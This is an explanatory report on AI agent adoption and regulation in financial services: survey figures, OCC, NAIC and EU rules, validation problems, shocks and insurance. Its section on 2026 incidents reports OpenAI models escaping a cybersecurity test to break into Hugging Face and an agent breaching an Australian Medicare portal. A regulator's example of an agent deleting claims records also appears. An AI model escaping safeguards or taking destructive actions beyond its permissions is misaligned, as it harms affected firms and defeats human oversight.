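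Fintechs led traditional institutions by 57% to 45%, but nearly all of the gap was in pilots. Among firms that answered the question about agents, 33% of fintechs and 24% of traditional institutions were piloting them, while 25% of fintechs and 23% of traditional institutions had deployed them more widely. The 2-point gap in wider deployment could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

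The Centre recruited firms through partner organisations, direct contact and LinkedIn, and warns that those more engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply. Of the 352 firms in the sample, 129 had fewer than 50 employees and only 19 had more than 50,000, so the results are a poor guide to the largest banks. The small firms probably did not inflate the figure for agent adoption, because 47% of them had adopted agents, compared with 57% of the larger firms.

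A firm could also count as an adopter while spending very little. Of the 149 fintechs that reported their spending, 67 spent less than $10,000 a year on AI of all kinds, which might pay for a few software subscriptions. In the late 1990s, RMS's clients paid an average of about $80,000 a year for catastrophe models and related services, so buying a model was a larger commitment.

Europe's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, has a more complete sample but older data. Its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) covers 347 insurers in 25 countries, which together collect an estimated 80% of the EU's insurance premiums, according to iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026). EIOPA published the results in February 2026 but had asked for answers by 15 July 2025 (EIOPA, 2025), so the answers were more than 16 months old by December 2026.

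Of the 347 insurers, 65% were using generative AI and another 23% planned to within three years. Most were still at the proof-of-concept stage, testing whether an idea worked. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that the insurers described 957 uses of generative AI, of which only 84 involved agents, mostly in early development. If the insurers reported all their agents, at most 84 of the 347, or 24%, had one at any stage. The share would be lower if some insurers had several.

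The newest figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), produced with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms took part and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

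The survey was voluntary, as Whittaker (2026) notes, and 91 firms did not complete the full version. If none of the 91 had agents, the share among all 196 firms would be 43%, and if all of them did, it would be 89%. Neither extreme is likely. The survey may overstate the share, because a firm with no agents has less reason to finish a long questionnaire about AI.

| Survey | When firms answered | Firms | Result for agents |
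|---|---|---|---|
| EIOPA | By July 2025 | 347 European insurers | 84 of 957 uses of generative AI, so probably at most 24% of insurers |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | October 2025 to January 2026 | 352 firms worldwide | 52% at some level, 23% beyond pilots |
| Bank of England and FCA | Published October 2026 | 105 UK firms | 80% have deployed agents |

### Why the figures differ so much

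The odds of a firm having agents were nearly four times as high in the British survey as in the earlier Cambridge survey. Adoption probably grew over that period, but the surveys covered different firms in different countries and may have used different definitions of an agent, so the difference is not a reliable measure of growth.

The most common agents in the British survey were coding agents and general office tools. A bank whose programmers use a coding agent therefore counts as an adopter even if no agent handles customer accounts.

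Reported uptake is much lower for a specific use of agents, even among the same firms. In the British survey, 80% of firms used AI agents, but only 16% used them for automated communication with customers, or 34% including firms that planned to.

The same applies to surveys by companies that sell AI. Such a company benefits from showing that its products are popular, so a low figure from one needs some explanation. The Cambridge report cites a survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA in which 42% of financial institutions were using or assessing agents, but only 21% had put them into production. The second figure is close to the Cambridge Centre's own 23% for firms beyond the pilot stage.

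Survey results also depend on who answers. Suppose a bank has ten departments, each with a 20% chance of using an agent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. In a survey of many such banks, about 89% of chief executives could truthfully say that their bank used agents, but only about 20% of department managers could say so of their own department, so the chief executives would wrongly appear to be exaggerating.

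The survey answers are probably somewhat exaggerated too. The Cambridge Centre's respondents included senior managers and heads of technology, and it did not independently verify their answers. It points out that the people who championed AI projects probably often completed the survey and had an incentive to report that the projects had made money.

British supervisors have asked about AI in general for longer, and found that 58% of firms used it in 2022, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. They caution that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit direct comparisons. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) reports that another 10% of firms in 2024 planned to start using AI within three years, which would have brought the total to 85% by 2027. The 2026 figure passed that level a year early. Because the respondents changed, this is only weak evidence that firms carry out such plans.

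### From trials to regular work

European insurers were still mostly testing generative AI in 2025. Lehtmets writes that 75% of their applications for customers were at the proof-of-concept stage. Agents were especially common in this less developed area. Of the 84 agentic uses in the survey, 49 (58%) were for customers, compared with 36% of all generative AI uses. An insurer gains more from an agent that can handle a whole conversation than from one that drafts a paragraph, but customers see its mistakes.

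A few of the insurers' agents were already in regular use, including systems that summarised telephone calls and chatbots that gave customers information about claims. A call summary is a clear case of working use, because an employee reads it and decides what to do. A chatbot is harder to classify. It does not decide whether to pay a claim, but a customer who is told by it that water damage is excluded may never submit one, and the insurer would then have no decision on record.

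Working use is also the most common kind in Britain, where firms mainly use agents to support people's decisions. PYMNTS's *Financial Firms Put AI to Work Across 27 Tasks, Study Finds* (2026) similarly reports that financial firms get their strongest results from AI in parts of the business that customers rarely see. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the trade association techUK, describes more ambitious systems. It reports that agents are detecting fraud in real time in live contact centres, and that these systems have moved from pilots to production. Such systems may be in working use, if they only warn an employee about a suspicious caller, or in decision use, if they block the caller's payment.

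Figures for AI in general are also easy to mistake for figures about agents. The Cambridge Centre asked firms about particular applications:

| Application, using AI of any kind | Fully deployed | Pilot or development |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | 42% | 33% |
| Fraud detection | 29% | 28% |
| Credit risk and underwriting | 26% | 28% |
| Insurance risk and underwriting | 7% | 13% |
| Claims management | 7% | 18% |

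Much of the 26% for credit risk could be conventional machine learning, similar to the credit scores that mortgage lenders adopted in the 1990s, so it should not be read as the share of firms where agents approve loans. The two insurance figures understate how common AI is among insurers, because their denominators include banks and payment companies that have no insurance claims to manage. But only 23 firms in the whole sample had fully deployed AI of any kind for claims, so agents that settle claims must have been rarer still.

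### How often does an agent decide?

The British survey has the best evidence on the use of agents in decisions, because the supervisors asked firms how much freedom they give their agents. A firm can appear in several rows of the table. The claims examples are hypothetical.

| What the agent may do | Share of firms | Example | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a decision | 80% | Summarises a claim for an adjuster | Working |
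| Act within fixed rules | 46% | Requests a missing document, or pays a claim that passes a checklist | Working or decision |
| Act alone except where a person must approve | 22% | Settles small claims and refers large ones | Working or decision |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | Handles a claim from the first call to the payment | Decision |

News reports focused on the 2%, which is two of the 105 firms. Even if the 105 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.2% to about 7%. Counting only those two firms would also understate how many use agents to make decisions. A firm in the 46% could have an agent that pays every claim under £500 that passes a checklist, and such an agent determines a payment. But the 46% would be a large overestimate, because it also includes firms whose agents only move files or request documents.

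The supervisors' questions about specific tasks narrow the range. For each of three tasks (carrying out trades, sending payments and approving outcomes for customers), at most 9% of firms, or nine of the 105, had agents that could do it or planned to have them within a year. The total could reach 27 if no firm appeared under more than one task, but the same few firms probably account for much of it. The number already using agents for any of these tasks must be lower still, since these figures include plans.

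Large trading firms also seem cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). These firms have plenty of money and technical staff, so they are presumably holding back for other reasons.

Buying and installing the software does not seem to be the main obstacle either. Two thirds of the AI vendors in the Cambridge survey said their clients went from purchase to full integration within six months. About one in nine reported more than a year, and most of these served insurers or other heavily regulated businesses. Vendors may understate these times, but even a year is short compared with the time regulators took to accept most of the older model classes.

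A survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY gives a very different impression, but it is a poor guide to how far agents make decisions in finance. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 41% of 1,754 senior business and government leaders said that their organisations let agents make or approve material decisions. Only 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. The survey covered many industries, and a "material business decision" could mean choosing a supplier or ordering stock, which does not carry the same legal duties as refusing someone a mortgage. The 41% figure also measures what organisations permit, and agents may rarely use that permission.

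Anonymous surveys can limit the plausible number of firms that let agents make decisions, but they cannot document a particular case. Documenting one would require a named firm, a description of what its agent may approve, and ideally a record of how often people reversed its decisions. In most of the better-described examples, the agent does not make the final decision. European insurers' chatbots give information about claims, and at the bank where an agent writes card-fraud rules, analysts approve each rule.

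Some firms may not know which kind of use they have. Of the British firms that completed the full survey, 94% had a firm-wide AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. Suppose an agent recommends a decision on 1,000 claims a month and an adjuster must approve each one. An adjuster who rejects 80 of them is clearly still deciding. But if the adjuster rejects none for a year, either the agent is very good or the adjuster has stopped checking, and the insurer cannot tell which without monitoring.

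Recognised use is harder to measure, because these surveys mainly cover what firms do, not what supervisors accept as evidence. The Cambridge Centre's separate survey of 130 regulators suggests that recognition will be difficult. In that survey, 79% of regulators said that being able to explain an AI system's output was critical or important to their objectives, but only 50% of financial firms had adopted methods for this. Limited expertise was the main constraint on overseeing AI for 68% of regulators, and state insurance regulators had the same problem with catastrophe models. However, 28% of regulators are piloting or using agents themselves, which gives them some experience.

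### Who supplies the models and the computing?

Financial firms mostly build on other companies' foundation models. In the Cambridge survey, 63% ran internal systems based on external models. OpenAI was the most common supplier, used by 76% of financial firms, followed by Google at 57%, Anthropic at 35% and the Chinese company DeepSeek at 15%.

These percentages add up to 183%, so the average firm used at least 1.8 suppliers and the figures can't be read as market shares. They also might count a firm that had tried a model once the same as one that ran its whole claims department on it. The answers date from late 2025 and January 2026, and the ranking of suppliers may have changed since, because firms can switch models faster than insurers could switch catastrophe models.

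Having several suppliers protects a firm only if its agents can work with more than one of them. Many insurers in Bermuda license two catastrophe models but use only one to add up their exposure. A bank could similarly pay for models from OpenAI and Google but still have to stop processing claims or loans if the model its main agent uses failed.

DLA Piper reports that European insurers tend to buy standard products for general office work but develop their own systems where they hope to gain a competitive advantage. Even the systems they develop usually depend on an existing model, either open-source or from another company. If the supplier changes its model, the insurer may have to test its agent again, much as insurers had to rerun their portfolios after RMS's 2011 update.

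Cloud computing is concentrated as well. The three largest providers serve more than 80% of the firms in the Cambridge survey, and Amazon serves 46%. In the British survey, the top three providers made up 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, up from 73% in 2024.

The 80% and the 79% measure different things. Suppose ten banks each rent computing from one large provider and one small one. The large providers then serve all ten banks but have only half of the relationships. To judge how many banks a failure could affect, a supervisor needs to know the share of firms served and which of those firms' systems would stop working.

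That second question matters more as firms hand important work to outside suppliers. Third parties provided 39% of British firms' AI systems in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms considered highly material, the share rose from 35% to 53%.

Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety. When the supervisors asked what held back their use of third-party AI, 40% named information security and operational resilience as major constraints, and 34% said they could not see enough of how the systems worked.

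## What do financial regulators require before an AI agent may decide?

As of late 2026, American and European regulators generally do not require a bank or insurer to get approval before letting an AI agent make decisions. They hold the firm responsible for what the agent does and can examine the firm's controls, often after the agent has started work. Suppose a home insurer wants an agent to approve or refuse claims below $5,000, and pay the valid ones, without an adjuster. Regulators have published plenty of questions about such an agent, but hardly any standards for what is good enough.

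### Guidance for American banks

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on how American banks should manage their models. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving".

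The agencies now define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A credit score fits that definition, so the guidance covers it. The guidance does not cover a bank's agent that looks up an applicant's score and then refuses the loan.

Even for credit scores the guidance is not binding. The OCC says it will not criticise a bank for failing to comply, and expects the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30bn in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that agents are still subject to the general risk-management expectations that apply to everything a bank does. But those expectations include little that is specific to agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would have to sort out many of the concerns about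 agents on their own.

The agencies promised to ask banks and others for information about AI, including agents. By October, banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners that deals mostly with generative AI and agents. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

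Under the OCC's framework, a bank may write down what an agent is for, what data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. These records are optional, because the framework sets no enforceable requirements or supervisory expectations, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank that expects an examiner to ask for them will probably prepare them anyway.

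State agencies also supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### A bulletin and a questionnaire for American insurers

Insurers have had specific guidance on AI for longer. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin, a template that each state's insurance department can issue to the companies it regulates. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* describes it as a guide to using AI in line with existing laws, such as those against unfair trade practices, rather than a model law or regulation. By April 2026 about half of the states had adopted it in full or in part, according to Hilton's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (2026).

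The bulletin tells insurers to include outside suppliers' systems in their AI controls. According to the trade site Coverager, the bulletin covers subjects including due diligence, testing, audit rights and continued monitoring. An insurer whose agent runs on another company's foundation model therefore cannot leave the checking to that company.

The NAIC has also written a questionnaire for examiners, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states, including California and Florida, began testing it on insurers in March 2026, and the NAIC planned to adopt a final version at its autumn meeting. States can choose whether to use it and which questions to ask. *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Request*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, warned that some states could require insurers to take part in the pilot.

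The draft the NAIC (2026) presented at the end of August separates three uses of AI. "Support" gives an employee information, "augmentation" suggests an answer, and "automation" involves no human intervention. The first two are working use and the third is decision use. If regulators collect the answers consistently, they could eventually have much better data than the surveys provide on how often agents decide.

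Stronger rules are under discussion. The NAIC is developing a registry of companies that supply insurers with data and models, mainly for underwriting and pricing. The law firm Alston & Bird sees the registry as a sign of closer attention to these suppliers, but says it is not designed as a licensing system and insurers will still have to check their suppliers. State regulators have also considered a model law on AI, but had not reached a decision, according to NAIC minutes (2025). In the same minutes, an insurers' trade association said the industry was united in seeing no need for one. In November 2026 California asked insurers how they use AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

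### The claims agent under examination

An examiner would look at the home insurer's agent early. The NAIC's draft counts decisions to deny or settle claims as having a direct consumer impact, and has a separate set of questions for high-risk models. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told state regulators in August that agents that pay claims need some of the strictest controls, while an agent that makes narrowly defined changes to policies may need fewer.

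The first three rows of this table are based on the NAIC's draft and the last two mainly on Imsirovic's presentation. The insurer's evidence is hypothetical.

| Step | What an examiner could ask | What the insurer could show |
|---|---|---|
| Document | What is the model's name and version, who built it, and can the insurer modify it? | A record that the agent may settle claims below $5,000 but may not cancel a policy |
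| Test | How did the insurer validate the model, and when did it last test it? | The agent's decisions on closed claims, next to the adjusters' decisions |
| Explain | How does the insurer make sure it can explain a decision? | The policy clause and photographs behind each refusal |
| Log | Can the insurer reconstruct what the agent did? | A timed record of every document read, message sent and payment made |
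| Supervise | Can a person override the agent, stop it and reverse its actions? | A tested off switch, and cases in which an adjuster changed the result |

The NAIC made some of these questions more demanding as a result of the pilot. According to its *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* summary of changes, the new draft asks insurers for an inventory of their models and adds questions on explainability and on how they test and govern vendors' models. It also asks whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced a system that affects consumers. This is a sensible question about the claims agent because an insurer that has dismissed its adjusters has fewer people who can take over when the agent fails.

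Imsirovic said that when asked about governance, insurers most consistently answered that a human is in the loop, but he had seen little documentation of their procedures. He suggested asking whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to challenge the AI's result. If an agent handles 1,000 claims a month and an adjuster spends ten minutes reviewing each, the reviews take 167 hours, about a full-time job. One-minute reviews would take 17 hours, but nobody could properly check a claim's photographs, policy and payment in a minute.

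The OCC's framework also allows for a second kind of supervision, "human-on-the-loop", in which a person watches the agent and can step in but does not approve each action. This would suit a claims agent better if its mistakes are easy to reverse. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $3,000 claim, for example, can apologise and pay it. But at the August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, gave the example of an agent that permanently deletes the company's claims records to free up storage space. A person watching the agent might notice only after the records had gone. The NAIC's draft asks insurers how they assess both an agent's autonomy and whether its actions can be reversed.

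The insurer is responsible for the agent's errors. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that the policy excludes a burst pipe, the insurer still owes the money and could face action for unfair claims handling. Whether the insurer can recover anything from the AI supplier depends mostly on their contract. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared this to supervising a nonhuman employee, and thought insurers should plan for shutting an agent down as they plan for losing a key member of staff.

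### The same agent in Europe, Britain and Singapore

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on the uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, though Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes an exception for detecting financial fraud. They also include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

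These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law postponed the duties for credit and insurance systems until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The Act's high-risk list does not include household insurance claims. An agent that denies a family's $4,000 claim for a damaged roof is therefore not subject to the high-risk duties, but a model that only suggests a health insurance premium may be. The Act classifies systems mainly by purpose, while the OCC tells examiners to consider consequences and how much authority the agent has.

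In August 2025, EIOPA issued an opinion on how European insurers should govern AI outside the high-risk category. It explains how supervisors should apply existing insurance rules to AI, and adds no new law. It covers record-keeping, explanations, human oversight and fair treatment of customers. Insurers are expected to do more where the risk is greater, and they remain responsible for systems they buy. The home insurer would need much the same file as in the United States.

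Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Omnibus clarified the scope of the grace period for high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027. Under the Act, such a system stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A bank might lose the exemption for its lending agent because the supplier replaced the foundation model, even if the bank changed nothing.

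Britain has relied on general rules. In 2025 the FCA said it did not plan extra regulations for AI and pointed to existing duties, including a regime that holds named senior managers accountable for their part of a firm. These duties make clear who is responsible for the claims agent, but not how well it must perform. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that explicitly include AI agents. Under these, firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it.

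### Why an agent is hard to validate

Validation usually means testing one version of a model and then relying on that version, on the assumption that the same inputs will give the same output. Catastrophe models suit this well because the event catalogue is fixed and vendors release new versions only occasionally. An agent can change after it has been tested, and it can give different outputs for the same inputs.

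Foundation models often produce different text from identical inputs, so an agent may take different steps on the same claim. Suppose an agent would approve a borderline water-damage claim in 90% of runs. Two runs will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the agent refuses the claim and the customer complains, a second run will probably approve it, which won't explain the refusal. The insurer needs a log of the original run, though even a full log is a less reliable record of the agent's reasons than of its actions.

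The supplier may also update the model. If an update raised the agent's error rate from 2% to 3%, the agent would make 10 more wrong decisions a month on 1,000 claims. With a standard statistical test, the insurer would need about 3,800 claims decided by each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 1,000 claims a month, the new version would take nearly four months to decide that many, and the supplier may have updated the model again by then.

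Running the same closed claims through both versions would be a quicker way for the insurer to compare their decisions. This is a good test of how an agent reads a file but a poor test of how it investigates, because a closed claim contains only the evidence that somebody asked for at the time. For example, the new version might have asked the customer for a photograph of the attic, which the file won't contain if nobody requested it.

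Rare, serious errors are even harder to rule out by testing. If the agent makes none in 1,000 test claims, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean 36 serious errors a year on 12,000 claims.

An agent's abilities can also change while its model stays the same. Imsirovic described tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave AI models ten times the computing budget for simulated cyberattacks, and their performance improved by 59% without retraining. An insurer could similarly change its agent's abilities by giving it more time, a new tool or wider permissions. Imsirovic therefore argued that approving the model may not be the same as approving the deployment.

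Tools that let agents act are spreading quickly. The institute and the Bank of England examined more than 177,000 tools that developers built for agents over 16 months. Tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter of usage to 65%, and the number of servers that can make payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures cover what developers built and used in general and don't measure what regulated firms allowed.

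A claims agent is in one way much easier to test than a hurricane model, because it makes about 250 decisions a week, while testing a hurricane model may take decades of storms. But those decisions are evidence mainly about the version of the agent that made them, with the tools it had that week.

Insurers can reduce the problem by fixing the model version for as long as the supplier allows and deciding in advance which changes require a new test. Imsirovic recommended such triggers, but warned that rights to test a supplier's model and be notified of updates can be hard to obtain. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that regulators are looking at systems' change histories. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework suggests adapting validation to how fast a system changes and how much its output varies. Neither the OCC's main principle nor the NAIC's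 questions specify an acceptable error rate for insurers or banks.

### Is there a letter of acceptability for an AI agent?

None of these regulators issues an equivalent of the letter Florida's commission gives to hurricane models. The NAIC's questionnaire helps an examiner decide what else to investigate, and an insurer that completes it receives no certificate. The OCC's framework has no approval step.

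The AI Act comes closest, because a high-risk system will need a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. For credit scoring and for life and health insurance, however, developers carry out the assessment and issue the declaration themselves, whereas Florida issues its letter after an inspection by specialists and a public vote.

American regulators approve particular uses of models when they review rate filings, but insurers don't normally file their claims decisions for approval. Regulators examine claims handling later, often by reviewing a sample of files or following up on complaints. The home insurer could therefore let its agent start paying claims without going through a process like the one that kept wildfire models out of California's overall rates until 2024.

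This also makes more work for the insurer. A company that files an accepted hurricane model in Florida does not have to defend the model's basic science from the beginning. The company with the claims agent has no such acceptance to rely on, and may have to make its case separately in every state where it sells policies. Under the NAIC's draft, a regulator may accept answers the insurer has already given to another state if they are still current, which could reduce some of this work.

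Separate reviews also make it easy to miss a weakness that many insurers share. If 20 insurers build claims agents on the same foundation model, 20 teams may test it, and each will see only its own results.

A shared review like Florida's would help with this, but a letter for a foundation model would certify very little. Florida's commission judges whether a model can estimate hurricane losses in one state. A foundation model has no single task, and the risk of a claims agent depends on its instructions, the systems it can access and the amount it can pay. A useful letter would cover one complete agent, such as a stated model version that settles water-damage claims below $5,000 with a fixed set of tools. Florida's letters last about two years, but a letter for an agent might have to expire the next time the supplier updated the model.

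## Could a shock make the use of AI agents jump as Andrew did for catastrophe models?

A shock could make the use of AI agents jump, but the clearest shocks so far have been accidents caused by agents, which would slow it down. Hurricane Andrew showed that insurers' old methods were badly wrong and that AIR's model was roughly right. An accident caused by an AI agent makes the new tool look worse compared with the employees it would have replaced.

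A shock like Andrew would have to combine a large loss under the old method with evidence that an agent would have done better. Suppose a bank loses $1bn to a fraud that its staff and older software missed. If the bank had been testing an agent that flagged the payments the day before, the agent's log would be as persuasive as AIR's fax to its clients. Without such a record, nobody could check a later claim that an agent would have caught the fraud.

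### Four kinds of shock

| Shock | Example | Likely effect on the use of agents |
|---|---|---|
| People or older systems fail where an agent would have succeeded | Staff miss a fraud that an agent on trial had flagged | Speeding |
| Agents fail | An agent pays thousands of invalid claims | Slowing, especially for decision use |
| A supplier withdraws a model | A government order or a bankruptcy | Ambiguous, since firms may add suppliers or give work back to people |
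| A competitor gains a sudden cost advantage | An insurer automates its claims and cuts its prices | Speeding |

The Bass model gives a rough idea of how much a shock could affect adoption. In the earlier example, 5% of firms used a tool and a favourable shock raised the share to 26% within a year, which would otherwise have taken more than five years. An accident that stopped all new adoption for a year would delay adoption by one year. If half of the existing users also gave up the tool, the delay would be nearly two and a half years.

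*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI accident could set adoption back a decade, as happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. In the Bass model, that would require the accident to keep firms cautious for many years. Nuclear power may be a misleading comparison, because a power station is a huge investment that takes years to build, while a bank can restrict an agent today and relax the limits next month. But a serious accident could lead to new laws, which are harder to reverse than a bank's own limits.

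The effect of an accident would also depend on how heavily firms relied on agents when it happened. Insurers kept using catastrophe models after the errors of 2004 and 2005 because they could not easily do without them. Most financial firms still use agents for trials or to help staff, so they could stop without much disruption. An insurer that had already dismissed its claims adjusters would find it much harder to stop.

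### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (2026). The break-in did not directly affect the financial industry, but Crosman's *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* (2026) called it a warning to banks deploying agents.

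Several large and mid-sized American banks took the warning seriously. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that they had set up teams to examine their own systems and were separating agents from critical systems. The banks were also limiting how long agents could keep working, denying them access to passwords, and preparing to continue operating if they had to shut an agent down.

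This is good evidence that the incident changed how banks control agents, but weak evidence that it changed how many banks use them. One unnamed source told Reuters that the incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models. The article gives no figures, and the Cambridge and EIOPA surveys were done too early to show any fall. Banks were also already tightening their controls before the break-in. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes restrictions on agents' access to customer accounts, but these mainly concern agents from outside the bank.

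Tighter controls could eventually make it easier for banks to use agents more widely. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, suggests that digital identities and better management of agents may solve many of the problems. A bank can more easily let an agent send payments if it can identify each agent, limit its access and replace it at short notice.

It is unclear whether the other incidents changed financial firms' use of agents. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government did not hear about it until September, and that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor. A bank might conclude that it needs its own record of what its agents do, because it cannot count on the supplier to warn it promptly.

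The US government caused a different kind of shock on 12 June, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). If an insurer's agent handled 1,000 claims a month and could run only on one of those models, staff would have to process about 625 claims by hand over the 19 days. At an hour each, the insurer would need about six adjusters.

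The insurer could avoid this by testing its agent on a second supplier's model, which could lead to more use of agents, or by keeping the six adjusters, which could lead to less. It could also run an open model on its own computers, where a supplier could not switch it off remotely. PYMNTS reports that the Hugging Face break-in revived the debate over open and closed models.

Security flaws in the programming language PHP came closest to a shock in favour of agents. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported in October that researchers had found the flaws in audits that used AI models. Websites had to install the fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws. A firm with thousands of servers could use agents to find and update them overnight. But attackers can use agents too, and a bank that buys an agent to update its servers may still not trust one to approve loans.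 According to SC Media UK, no mass attack had followed by 26 October, so no disaster had discredited slower methods.

None of these events gave one financial firm a sudden cost advantage over another, although insurers have a strong incentive to look for one. Carrier Management reported that Mike McGavick, a former chief executive of the insurer XL Group, told actuaries that operating costs had taken 12 to 14 cents of every premium dollar for years. If AI agents cut those costs by a quarter, an insurer could lower its prices by about 3% without reducing its profit. McGavick, who chairs a company that sells AI to insurers, expects falling prices to make insurers look harder at their expenses.

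So far, the savings from AI are not obvious enough to cause a rush, and firms that cannot see a competitor's advantage are unlikely to hurry to match it. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), 40% of respondents reported higher profits from AI and 43% reported no change. Among large financial institutions, 76% found the value of AI hard to measure.

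### Who could play the reinsurers' part?

After Andrew, reinsurers and rating agencies wanted modelled losses from insurers, which made catastrophe models hard to avoid. The companies that could put similar pressure on financial firms mostly have reason to ask how a firm controls the agents it uses, rather than why it doesn't use them.

Insurers are the most obvious candidates, because banks buy insurance against hacking, lawsuits and costly mistakes. They may now be encouraging the use of agents by accident. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was "silent", meaning that it fell under policies that do not mention AI or charge for it.

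Suppose a bank's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50m loss, an average cost of $500,000 a year. If the bank's existing policy covers such losses, the insurer bears that cost without charging for it. If the policy excludes them, the bank bears the cost, and an agent that saves it $2m a year would still be worth having, but one that saves $400,000 would not.

Insurers have begun to write such exclusions. ISO, the Verisk business that sells standard policy wording, has produced three for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use them. The exclusions apply to general liability policies and remove cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as those caused by advertising, so they would matter little to a bank whose agent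 wrongly refuses a loan.

*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a firm's services and are more relevant to banks. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard.

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Some are discussing an exclusion for losses that one AI model causes at many companies. Others may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber loss. If so, a company could be left without cover when an agent uses its normal access to overpay 10,000 claims. Working use would be less affected, because an employee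 would still approve each payment.

Reinsurers could turn these scattered decisions into a common requirement. Trout and colleagues recommend that reinsurers require insurers to track their exposure to AI, use consistent wording and exclude losses that could hit many customers at once, such as those from a fault in a widely used foundation model. Many contributors work in insurance, and the lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

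Such requirements could slow adoption at first and speed it up later. In 1894 insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, which was causing new kinds of fires. Insurers came to use its mark to decide whether equipment was insurable, and the mark later became part of the law. A similar certificate for agents would exclude some products but make it easier for cautious banks to buy the rest. One startup, Harbor, has raised $10m to monitor companies' agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

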